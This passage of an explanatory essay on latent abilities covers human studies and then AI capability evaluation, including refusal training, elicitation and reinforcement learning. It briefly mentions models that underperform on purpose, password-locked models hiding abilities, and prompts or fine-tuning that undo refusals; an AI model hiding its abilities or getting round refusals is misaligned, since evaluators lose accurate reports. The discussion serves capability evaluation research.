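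Four people then practised three times a day on three days, and their speed more than doubled. The researchers kept changing the course, so the four can't just have memorised it. Macmillan's *Can Humans Track a Scent?*, a textbook page, gives the speeds as about one inch per second at first and two after practice. The students' success at the start is evidence that they could already follow a trail, if slowly, but the improvement is only evidence that the four could learn to follow one faster. Four people are too few to show how much most people would improve.

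Porter and colleagues suggested that the poor reputation of human smell "may reflect, in part, behavioral demands rather than ultimate abilities". *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks of vision* concludes instead that people are extremely bad at finding their way by smell, noting that the students had ten minutes to cover a distance that would take about five seconds by sight. Even at the speed they reached with practice, they would take about 40 times as long as someone who could see the trail.

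These views are compatible, because "people can track a scent" is as incomplete as "she can tutor". Many people can follow a ten-metre trail of chocolate scent across a lawn if they can take their time. It doesn't follow that they have a hidden ability to find their way around a town by smell, or that practice would ever make them as good as a dog. Dogs sniff about six times a second, which Porter and colleagues think may partly explain why they track better than people.

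Some related evidence suggests that people can use smell to find a place. Jacobs, Arter and colleagues (2015), in *Olfactory Orientation and Navigation in Humans*, led people to a random spot in a room containing two odours, disoriented them and asked them to return. Participants got closer to the spot when they could smell than when they could not smell, see or hear. But returning to a spot is a different task from tracking a scent, so the evidence for scent-tracking still comes mostly from Porter's 32 students.

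### Children who don't rehearse

Adults often repeat a short list to themselves to remember it. Psychologists call this rehearsal. In 1966 John Flavell, David Beach and Jack Chinsky tested 60 children, aged about five, seven and ten, to find out when children begin to rehearse. Each child saw seven pictures of things such as an apple, a comb and an owl. An experimenter pointed to several in order, and the child had to point to the same ones afterwards.

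On some trials the child first had to wait 15 seconds, wearing a toy space helmet with the visor down. Meanwhile another experimenter, who had practised lip-reading, watched the child's lips for the names of the pictures. The children never had to speak, and only two of the 20 five-year-olds named any pictures during the task.

Flavell and his colleagues took this to support the idea of a *production deficiency*, in which a child could use a strategy and it would help her, but she doesn't use it unprompted. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children* contrasts this with a "mediational" deficiency, in which a child uses the strategy but it helps her less than it would help an older child. If five-year-olds have only a production deficiency, telling them to name the pictures should be enough to improve their memory.

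At the end of the session, the experimenters told the children to name the pictures aloud while watching and again while pointing. They gave no such instruction for the 15-second wait, yet more children now spoke during the wait as well. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, repeated the experiment with 977 children in 17 laboratories and found the same increase. The percentages of children who spoke during the wait were:

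| Age | 1966, no instruction | 1966, told to name pictures | 2021, no instruction | 2021, told to name pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10% | 35% | 39% | 61% |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 56% | 72% |
| 7 | 35% | 65% | 69% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 66% | 83% |

The naming instruction also helped the younger children remember longer lists in the 2021 experiment. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, even though the trials with this instruction always came last, because on the earlier trials children under ten did slightly worse on whichever task came second.

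In 1967 Flavell, Keeney and Cannizzo ran a more direct test, starting with 89 children in Minnesota. They picked out those who rarely rehearsed and told them to whisper the names while they waited. The children managed this with very little instruction and then remembered about as much as children who had rehearsed without being told. But when the experimenters let them choose whether to rehearse, more than half stopped, and their memory got worse again.

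The children who rehearsed only when told to could already rehearse in one clear sense. They could talk, they knew the names, and they started as soon as someone asked them to. On Jaster's success view, the relevant situations are those in which a child intends to rehearse, and the children nearly always succeeded in those. Unlike the scent-trackers, who needed several days of practice to double their speed, the children started whispering without any practice.

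It is less clear that they could remember the longer lists. They were trying to remember the pictures and failed because they didn't think of naming them. They were a little like Maisy at the safe, who could dial any ten digits but didn't know which ones. The comparison works less well for the children who stopped, because they had used the method and it had worked. Perhaps they didn't notice that it was helping, or found it tiresome. Such a child can rehearse, but a parent would be wrong to expect her to do it at school.

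The 2021 results also suggest that young children leave less of this ability unused than it seemed in 1966. In the replication, 76% of five-year-olds named pictures at least once without any instruction, compared with 10% in the original, though they had 16 trials in which to do so and Flavell's children had six. Elliott and colleagues also suggest that children may now be more willing to speak in front of an unfamiliar adult, perhaps because more of them have been to preschool. If so, some of the silent children in 1966 may have been shy, and some may have rehearsed without moving their lips.

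A young child's own account is weak evidence about what she can do, because she may use a strategy and not report it. In the replication, the experimenters asked the children how they had tried to remember the pictures. Among the five-year-olds whom observers had seen or heard naming pictures, 40 mentioned it and 111 didn't. Most ten-year-olds who had named pictures did mention it.

The instruction left some differences between the children. Many had trouble naming the pictures in time with the computer, and some did so only after reminders. Those who had spoken during the wait before the instruction still remembered more on average once everyone had received it. Some of them may have had better memories. It's also possible that children who rehearse without being told to are better at it, in which case the others lacked a little of the skill as well as the habit.

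### What cashiers do when someone times them

Adults can know how to do something faster and still not do it. In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' typical and maximum performance. For typical performance, they used the speed and accuracy that the shops' electronic tills recorded on ordinary shifts. For maximum performance, they asked the cashiers to process a standard load of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could. By their definition, a test measures maximum performance when people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort.

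The fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on an ordinary day. The correlations between cashiers' maximum and typical speeds were only about 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that typical speed could be predicted perfectly from maximum speed, and 0 would mean that the two had no straight-line relationship.

A low correlation between ordinary speed and test speed may mean that some people hold back more than others. It doesn't show how much faster people worked in the test, since the correlation would have been 1 if every cashier had worked exactly 20% faster. Suppose that Ann scans 20 items a minute on an ordinary shift and 22 in the test, while Ben scans 16 and then 26. Ann is faster on ordinary shifts, but Ben can scan faster and leaves far more of his ability unused. Part of the low correlation may also come from measurement noise, since a small mishap, such as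 dropping a tin, can affect the result of a short test.

Other researchers have since compared typical and maximum performance in many kinds of work, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman estimated the average correlation between the two at 0.42. If scores followed a bell curve with that correlation and we picked two workers at random, the one with the better maximum performance would also have the better typical performance about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task and the setting of the study, so we shouldn't apply 0.42 to every job. Ability was more closely related to maximum than to typical performance, as we would expect if ordinary work also reflects how hard people choose to try.

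In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson looked at effort more directly by giving 138 people an internet-search task under typical and maximum conditions. Participants' motivation rose under the maximum conditions, which supports the explanation that people do better when watched partly because they try harder.

Ben could have scanned faster on any morning if he had wanted to. He already knew how to scan before the test and, unlike the five-year-olds, he wasn't missing a strategy. The conditional analysis fits his case well because, under it, his ability depends on what he would do if he tried, and on most mornings he isn't trying to scan as fast as possible. His slow shifts are therefore poor evidence that he lacks the ability.

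Scanning 26 items a minute for a few minutes doesn't show that a cashier can keep it up until closing time. Beus and Whitman found that time-related features of the studies they examined had little effect on the correlation, which is a reason to doubt that stamina explains most of the gap. But we can't learn from a correlation whether Ben would still be scanning quickly at six o'clock. To find out, his manager would have to give him a reason to try all day and then check his scanning speed on the till.

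### Pulling harder than one's hardest

Ben can speed up by deciding to, but it is less clear whether people already trying their hardest have anything in reserve. Michio Ikai and Arthur Steinhaus tested this in *Some Factors Modifying the Expression of Human Strength* (1961) by measuring how hard people could pull with the muscles that bend the elbow. The participants made one all-out pull a minute for half an hour, according to *integrative bodybuilding do not forget what you already know*, an article on the strength-training site elitefts. In some sessions, an experimenter standing behind them fired a starting pistol without warning shortly before several of the pulls, and the participants shouted as loudly as they could during the last pull. In others, they took alcohol, adrenaline or amphetamine, or pulled under hypnosis. Changes in average strength ranged from a 26.5% gain to a 31% loss.

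Ikai and Steinhaus concluded that the muscles set the true limit on strength, and that acquired inhibitions keep people from reaching it. On this view, a shout or a gunshot briefly removes an inhibition without making the arm any stronger. Fara might similarly say that fear masks a man's ability to tutor.

Later studies support the effect of shouting most strongly. Takarada and Nozaki (2021), in *Shouting strengthens maximal voluntary force and is associated with augmented pupillary dilation*, asked 19 students to squeeze a handle as hard as they could, five times while shouting and five times in silence. About half did the silent squeezes first. Shouting raised the average force from about 260 newtons to 304. The paper reports a typical increase of roughly 15%, and cites increases of 12% in Ikai and Steinhaus's experiment and 9.5% in a study of martial artists' shouts. Takarada and Nozaki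 describe the extra force as a "latent ability" that ordinary exertion hides.

They also found a possible mechanism. A magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement briefly interrupts a muscle's activity, and researchers use the length of this pause as a measure of inhibition. The pause was shorter when the students shouted, at 179 milliseconds instead of 195. But the electrical activity recorded from the forearm muscle didn't change reliably, so it is unclear where the extra force came from. Another possible explanation is that the students knew which condition they were in, and being told not to shout in the silent one made some of them hold back.

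Anzak and colleagues (2011) asked nine patients with Parkinson's disease to grip a device as fast and as strongly as possible. The patients gripped harder when a 96-decibel sound accompanied the signal to start, whether or not they had taken their medication. The sample was tiny, and Parkinson's disease affects the control of movement, so the result is weak evidence of how much strength a healthy person has in reserve.

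The evidence on hypnosis is much weaker. *The effects of post-hypnotic suggestion on muscular performance* (De Giorgio, Vieira and Buzzachera, 2025) cites a later study that found a gain of about 15% in the heaviest weight experienced lifters could manage, and two early ones that found no difference in grip strength between hypnotised and awake people. In the paper's own experiment, a single session of hypnosis made a negligible difference to muscular performance. The 1961 experiments also seem to have lacked placebo controls, so the participants' expectations may account for part of the gains.

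A more direct way to look for unused strength is to stimulate a muscle electrically while a person is pulling as hard as she can. The British physiologist P. A. Merton described such a test in 1954. The stimulus adds force only if part of the muscle is still idle. Researchers using this method have since usually found that healthy people who are used to the test activate their elbow muscles to more than 90%, though the figure varies with the muscle and the technique. Full activation would add about 11% to a person's force if she were at 90% activation, and about 5% if she were at 95%.

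This is good evidence against a large hidden reserve of strength, at least in people who are doing their best. Some of Ikai and Steinhaus's participants may have been holding back. The elitefts article describes a woman who had learned as a girl to be ashamed of being athletic, and who more than doubled her pull after a hypnotic suggestion removed the association. If the story is accurate, she probably had the strength already and was holding back without meaning to. The article also describes an experienced weightlifter who pulled no harder under hypnosis than awake. He may have learned through training to use nearly all his strength. These are only two people in a second-hand account, but their results are what we would expect from the muscle tests.

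Even if the reserve is real, a person may not have the ability to use it. Suppose a woman can't open a jar in silence, however hard she tries, but a 10% stronger grip would loosen the lid. The conditional analysis seems to imply that she can't open it, since she is trying and the lid doesn't move. But if she can shout and knows that shouting strengthens her grip, she has a practically available way to open the jar, so she is able to open it on the account of Mandelkern and colleagues. If the extra force would come only from an unexpected pistol shot behind her, her muscles are capable of opening the jar, but she has no way to make them do it.

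## What is it for an AI model to have a capability?

The experimenters who tested people's strength could change the circumstances with a shout, a pistol shot or a hypnotic suggestion. People who test AI models can change far more, and the results often change too, so it can be hard to decide which results show what a model can do.

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to an input called a prompt. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Other software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Because the choice is usually partly random, the same prompt may get a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. A company that offers the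 model to the public may also put its own instructions before the user's message and block some replies.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function alone. They treat everything else, including the prompt, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is examining a vase. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that if every test of a model used the same extra software, it would make sense to count that software as part of the model. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, similarly distinguish a trained system on its own, the same system with tools or a person's guidance, and the system and the person as a unit. The unit might be able to solve logic problems even if the system can't on its own.

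### Random words and stored answers

Harding and Sharadin think that people who build and test models mostly rely on the simple view that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some conditions. To apply this view, a tester needs a set of questions and a standard for success. In a test of two-digit addition, each question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives their sum.

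The view requires reliability because a single success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a language model produces. But if its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, the chance of its producing a particular ten-token sentence would be about 1 in 10^47, and it can do almost nothing interesting. If UNIFORM did produce the sentence, it would have been able to in one sense, as a hopeless darts player who hits the bull was able to hit it. Harding and Sharadin say that this isn't the sense that matters to people evaluating models. How much reliability we should require depends on the task. If the task is producing hate speech, one success may be enough to worry about.

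Their second requirement is to respect Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Kevin, their human example, can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, and he keeps this ability when he is distracted or the light is bad. Similarly, a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another while its parameters stay the same. The simple view allows for this because it requires only that the model succeed reliably in *some* conditions.

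The simple view fails their third requirement, that successes must not be coincidental. Kevin might have already seen every vase in the test and memorised which ones are forgeries. Or he might only be able to tell worn vases from well-preserved ones, and in this collection the worn ones all happen to be forgeries. In both cases he would get a high score every time without being able to detect forgeries.

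Language models can succeed by coincidence too. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the user tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 and it happens to output 57. Harding and Sharadin's real examples also include BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 researchers found that simple shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences shared many words, could explain most of BERT's success, and that it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

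The conclusion is less obvious when the stored answers are useful. Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in scoring well on tests would prefer the table, while one who thinks scores are only evidence of what is going on inside the program would prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. For Harding and Sharadin, it matters which questions the program will be given. If no new vase will ever come up for sale, an auctioneer could reasonably employ the Kevin who has memorised the vases, even though he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries.

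### Success when the model tries

To rule out coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition modelled on the conditional analysis of human ability. Their account is roughly this:

A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

They describe such a model as "trying", but they say nothing depends on the word. In their view, an explanation is better if it better predicts what the model would have done in different circumstances. This suggests a two-part behavioural test. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

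| What the user asks for | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of 23 and 34 | Answer changes to 58 | Answer stays at 57 | Yes |
| 57, whatever the question | Answer stays at 57 | Answer stays at 57 | No |
| A random number from 50 to 60 | Answer may change | Answer may change | No |

An attempt can also fail. A model that added each column but never carried would output 52 for 27 + 35. Its answers would depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so it would pass the test for trying even though it got this sum wrong.

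In the evaluation procedure based on this test, a tester chooses many questions and a set of background conditions, runs the model, and discards every output that isn't an attempt to answer, using a criterion she set beforehand. She then calculates how often the remaining outputs are right. She repeats this with other sets of conditions, and if the model is reliable under any of the sets she tries, it has the capability.

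Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 sums. It attempts 900 of them and gets 855 right, and on the other 100 it changes the subject. It has answered 85.5% of all the sums correctly, but 95% of those it attempted. The lower figure is more useful to a shopkeeper who wants the model to add up bills, because he needs an answer every time. The higher figure is a better estimate of how well the model adds, if the sums it avoided were no harder than the rest.

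If the model had attempted only 20 sums and got 19 right, its success rate would also be 95%, but the evidence would be much weaker. By a standard statistical method, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 75% and nearly 100%, while 855 out of 900 narrows the range to between about 93% and 96%. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions about a whole task when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

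They also think that a fair comparison between two models should give each one the conditions that suit it best, even if this means different prompts. A tester could find a prompt that gives away the answers, but a model that merely copies an answer from its prompt isn't trying to do the task, so the procedure discards those outputs. The procedure doesn't remove luck, though. If a model's true success rate is 50% with each of 50 prompts, and the tester tries every prompt on 100 questions, the best score will probably be around 61%. She should check the winning prompt on new questions before she relies on it.

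### Refusals and filters

Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust the first model. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, this training affects how often a model tries, not whether it would succeed if it tried. They point out that the training changes the parameters relatively little, that the usual methods penalise large departures from the model's original outputs, and that users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals.

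Suppose that before this training, a model attempts 950 out of 1,000 requests for a convincing phishing email and succeeds 760 times. After the training, it attempts only 10 and succeeds 8 times. Its success rate over all requests has fallen from 76% to 0.8%, but it still succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the ability is unchanged, so a tester would want to find a prompt that the model refuses less often. A model may also appear to try while doing worse than it could, and this procedure would then underestimate its ability.

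A company might instead leave the model alone and add a filter that blocks harmful replies. If the filter worked perfectly, the model and the filter together would be unable to give a user hate speech. Harding and Sharadin say that the model would keep the ability and the filter would only mask it, as packing foam masks the fragility of a glass. They seem right, because someone could remove the filter without changing the model. But a tester who could reach the model only through the filter would see no hate speech whether or not the model could produce it, so she would have to test the model without the filter.

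A perfect refusal is a harder case, because there is nothing to remove. Suppose that training left a model that would never attempt to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be natural to say that training had removed the ability. This is Lehrer's problem about the man who cannot choose a red sweet. Treating the ability as a disposition may not help, since *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that such accounts have some of the same problems as the conditional analysis.

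Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true of such a model. They suggest that their account could, if necessary, borrow the requirement in *Agentive Modals* that some suitable action be practically available. They would measure an action's availability to a language model by the probability that the model produces text that counts as performing it. A hypothetical model that never attempts hate speech would then lack the ability to produce it, while an actual model that usually refuses would have the ability as long as some prompt made an attempt likely. Both answers are sensible, but this measure makes the ability a matter of degree. If better training gradually made an attempt less likely under every prompt, there would be no obvious point at which the model lost the ability.

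### Whether a model can try

Some people will object that a language model cannot try to do anything. If only agents have abilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, a model that isn't an agent has only dispositions, as a glass does. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* also starts from a contrast between the dispositions of objects and the abilities of agents.

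Whether AI models are agents is disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that many AI systems are agents with beliefs and desires, if a belief represents how things are and a desire represents a target or a ranking of outcomes. Even if training only reduces a measure of error, some of the internal states it produces could play these roles. A critic can answer that talking as if a system had beliefs is useful but doesn't show that it has them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people's habits of interpretation can lead them to describe a system this way, whatever its capacities.

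Harding and Sharadin don't need to settle this. For convenience they assume that models are not agents, and they note that people already say that a warmer atmosphere "is able to" hold more moisture. Their test for trying depends only on which description best predicts the outputs. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point, that attributing beliefs and desires to a system may help researchers predict and explain what it does even if they never agree on whether it has a mind. So the objection is a reason to avoid the word "trying", but not the procedure.

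A more serious difficulty is that two descriptions may both fit. The model that never carries outputs 52 for 27 + 35. "It is adding each column separately" predicts this output, whereas "it is adding" predicts 62. If a model is trying to do whatever best predicts its outputs, then this one isn't trying to add, and the tester should discard its mistakes instead of counting them. By the behavioural test, it is trying to add, because that test requires only that the output depend on the numbers and not on the wording. The child who thinks that a third plus a quarter is two sevenths is clearly trying to add fractions, but we know this partly because she wants to get her homework right. We may have no such independent evidence about a model.

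Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits of the test. In translation, for example, the tester can reword the instruction, but if she rewords the sentence to be translated, she can't expect the same output. It is also unclear how much she must reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful. And if two capabilities would produce the same outputs in every condition, such as a real understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it, no behavioural test could distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model to find out directly, for example, whether it carries digits when it adds.

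### How hard a task it can do

Other researchers define a capability by the difficulty of the tasks a model can do. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, argues that success at one task is poor evidence about others. Computers were better than any human at chess by the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to reach that level at Go. He therefore prefers to evaluate abilities, by which he means potential capacities that allow someone to acquire skills. This is closer to Kenny's "capacity for capacities" than to already being able to do something.

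The usual way to relate ability to difficulty comes from item response theory, a branch of psychology that studies test results. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply success falls as questions get harder. If the difficulty equals the ability, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose that a model has an ability of 4 and that a is 1.5:

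| Difficulty of question | Chance of success |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 6 | 5% |

This model would score about 93% on a test with 80% of its questions at level 2 and 20% at level 3, but about 16% on a test with 80% at level 5 and 20% at level 6. Its ability is 4 in both cases, so this approach avoids the common mistake of treating a score on one set of questions as a measure of what the model can do.

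Testers traditionally work out a question's difficulty from how well a group of people or models do on it, so a model's estimated ability can depend on which others are in the group. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain, a 2025 method by Zhou and colleagues avoids this. A language model rates every question using written descriptions of each level of difficulty for several kinds of ability. The tester can then estimate the tested model's abilities from how its success rate falls as the level rises. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method, the results also allow researchers to predict how a model will do on new tasks and explain its failures.

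This is similar to Jaster's success view, with the situations arranged by difficulty. It has an advantage for latent abilities, because a model that has never been given a task may have a record on others that make the same demands. The main risk is that the descriptions leave out something that makes a task hard for a model. Hernández-Orallo points out that when he was writing, robots had been cleaning floors in people's homes for years, but none could properly clean a table covered with objects. Few people would have guessed that cleaning the table was so much harder.

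A system's measured ability may also be low for reasons other than a lack of ability. The formula doesn't account for whether the system tried, so a refusal counts as a failure. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address part of this problem by also measuring propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system tends to do, much like Ryle's tendencies.

In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model, more of a capability always improves the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one of their examples, a system has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500, though either may be able to do the arithmetic. To separate the effect of propensity from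 a lack of ability, the researchers used questions so easy that a lack of ability was unlikely to cause a failure. They tested six families of language models after pushing their propensities in one direction or the other, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

Their propensities differ slightly from Harding and Sharadin's notion of trying. The cautious system is trying to choose well but choosing badly, while a model that refuses isn't choosing at all. But both approaches separate what a model can do from what it usually does, and a tester could use both by recording how often a model attempts questions at each difficulty level and how often its attempts succeed.

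### One good prompt in ten

Several definitions from 2026 rely on consistent success and make no reference to trying. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it is above a threshold. This excludes lucky guesses, but not memorised answers, which may let a model solve the problem every time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern across groups of similar questions. It treats a single failure as needing explanation, because the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer.

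*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, separates a task from the steps it depends on. Suppose a model has to read two numbers from a chart and add them. It might get 50% of the totals right unaided, but 90% if the tester supplies the correct numbers. The paper calls the first figure natural capability and the second intrinsic capability. This model can add fairly well but has trouble reading charts. Its 90% score doesn't show that it can total the numbers in a chart, just as the accountant's skill at arithmetic doesn't show that she can tutor.

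*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline, and small changes in wording make little difference. Suppose that a model answers 95% of a set of four-option questions correctly with one prompt, but only 20% with each of nine others. Its average is 27.5%, which is not clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. If the ten prompts are worded much alike, the model also fails the second condition. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the model has the capability, as long as the 95% comes from real attempts.

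*The Master Key Hypothesis* has a separate category for such a model. It calls a capability latent if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. "Latent" seems the right word here, because the successful prompt doesn't change the model. But somebody who doesn't know which prompt works is in much the same position as Maisy in front of the safe. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what people can do with a model from what the model can do, and here the two may well differ.

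## Does more prompting or training reveal an AI's ability or create it?

The line that *The Master Key Hypothesis* draws between prompting and further training is less clear than it looks, because prompts can also teach, and some training teaches almost nothing. If a prompt included a grammar and dictionary of a language that the model was never trained on, the model could use them to translate, much as the cyclist used the leaflet to mend his tyre. A short burst of training might only stop a model from refusing.

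Testers can keep a copy of an AI model from before its training, give that copy and the trained model the same thousand problems, and measure how much computation the training took. They can't make the same comparison with a person. Once a teacher has briefed Owen about the pencil, nobody can test how he would have done without the briefing.

### Prompts, examples and light training

Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or light training that bring out a model's best performance. A tester might reword the question, add a few solved examples before it, tell the model to write out its reasoning before answering, or change how the software picks each token. Harding and Sharadin think these techniques help in different ways. Solved examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task. Telling it to reason step by step doesn't affect whether it attempts the task, but makes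 an attempt more likely to succeed. This resembles telling Flavell's children to whisper the names of the pictures, since the instruction gives the model a strategy it can use at once.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes the parameters, and Harding and Sharadin identify a model partly by its parameters. On their view, fine-tuning produces a new model, whose success doesn't count as the original model's success. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one starting from its parameters. But if the fine-tuned model succeeds after very little computation compared with the original training, they count this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They also suggest that the amount of computation could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

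The proposal works well for refusals. Harding and Sharadin cite research in which fine-tuning easily undid a model's training to refuse harmful requests, even when the fine-tuning wasn't meant to. The model is unlikely to have learned only then, from harmless examples, how to write hate speech.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested fine-tuning on models with known hidden abilities. They had trained these models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden performance without the password. Fine-tuning on one locked task sometimes unlocked others too. This is better evidence that fine-tuning reveals an ability rather than creating it, since demonstrations of one task are unlikely to teach a different one.

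Training that takes little computation can still create an ability. Fine-tuning could teach a model the ten digits that open Maisy's safe with hardly any computation, even though the model didn't know them before. So a tester needs to know what the training material contained as well as how much computation was used. If the material included the answer, or a method the model had never used, the training may have created the ability.

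### Training by reward

Much of the recent argument concerns reinforcement learning, or training by reward. When developers use it for maths and programming, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks the results. Training then makes the model more likely to write what led to right answers and less likely to write what led to wrong ones. The model gets no worked solutions, only a mark for each attempt. Since every solution comes from the model, it may only be learning to do more often what it could already do sometimes.

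Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by comparing trained models with the "base" models from which their training had started. The tests covered maths, programming and questions about images. Each model had many tries at a problem, which counted as solved if at least one try was right. The trained models did better with a single try, but as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, with 128 tries at each, a large base model's share of problems solved was about nine percentage points higher than its trained version's.

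Training can raise a model's score on a single try but reduce the number of problems it solves given many tries. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any try. Training raises the chance to 60% on 80 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 20.

| Model | Problems solved with 1 try, on average | Problems solved with 256 tries, on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 5 | 100 |
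| Trained | 48 | 80 |

Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one of their own training runs. The model's score with a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while its score with 256 tries fell.

They concluded that current training by reward does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions that the trained model had written, although they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, did better than its base model with both few and many tries.

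### What many tries can show

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small chance grows quickly:

| What the model does | Chance per try | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solves the problem occasionally | 1% | 256 | 92% |
| Guesses blindly among four options | 25% | 16 | 99% |
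| Guesses a whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 64% |

The last row matters because answers in the AIME, an American maths competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program with no mathematical ability would probably get the right answer to most of the problems by guessing at random 1,024 times on each.

Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check for lucky guesses. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school maths problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. Among the hardest AIME problems it solved, six cases were clear, and five of those had at least one correct line of reasoning. Their results for programming were similar, and a program seldom passes a full set of tests by luck. So guesswork probably doesn't explain most of the base models' successes.

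It is still a stretch to say that a model has a latent ability to solve a problem because it succeeds once in a hundred tries. On Jaster's success view, a rate of 1% is too low for nearly any purpose. Somebody has to recognise the right answer among about 99 wrong ones to benefit from it. A programmer with good tests can do this automatically, so with 256 tries the model and the tests together would solve the problem 92% of the time. But a pupil who asks the same model for homework help gets one answer, which is nearly always wrong.

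A model that writes out valid reasoning once in a hundred tries does far better than chance. It must already have much of what the solution requires, even if it can't yet put it together reliably.

### Does longer training add anything?

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues disagreed with Yue's conclusion in another 2025 paper, *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many tries the base model had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak, as on some logic puzzles. On some maths tests where the base model was already strong, the trained model's score when allowed many tries stayed level or fell.

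Two small studies mostly support Yue's side. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 tries. After training by reward, it solved 19, none of which were among the ten the base model had missed. The study used standard training, so it didn't test ProRL's method. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a base model got wrong when the software always picked the most likely token, but got right after training. When the software picked tokens randomly instead, the base model solved the problems 23.5% of the time on a single try, and solved all 29 within 64 tries. But the paper also found that longer training produced a modest, real improvement in reasoning.

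Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their base models on maths and physics. Testers limit how many tokens a model may write, and a solution that hasn't reached an answer by then scores zero. Under tight limits, most of the change in scores after training came from whether models finished within the limit. On one group of problems, chosen because the trained models did better on them under a tight limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 16 times as many tokens, the base models scored 80%. They seem to have already been able to solve many of these problems, but ran out of tokens before finishing.

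Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved in eight tries. Eight is a small number, since a model with a 10% chance per try would fail all eight 43% of the time. For 121 of the problems, further checks gave these results:

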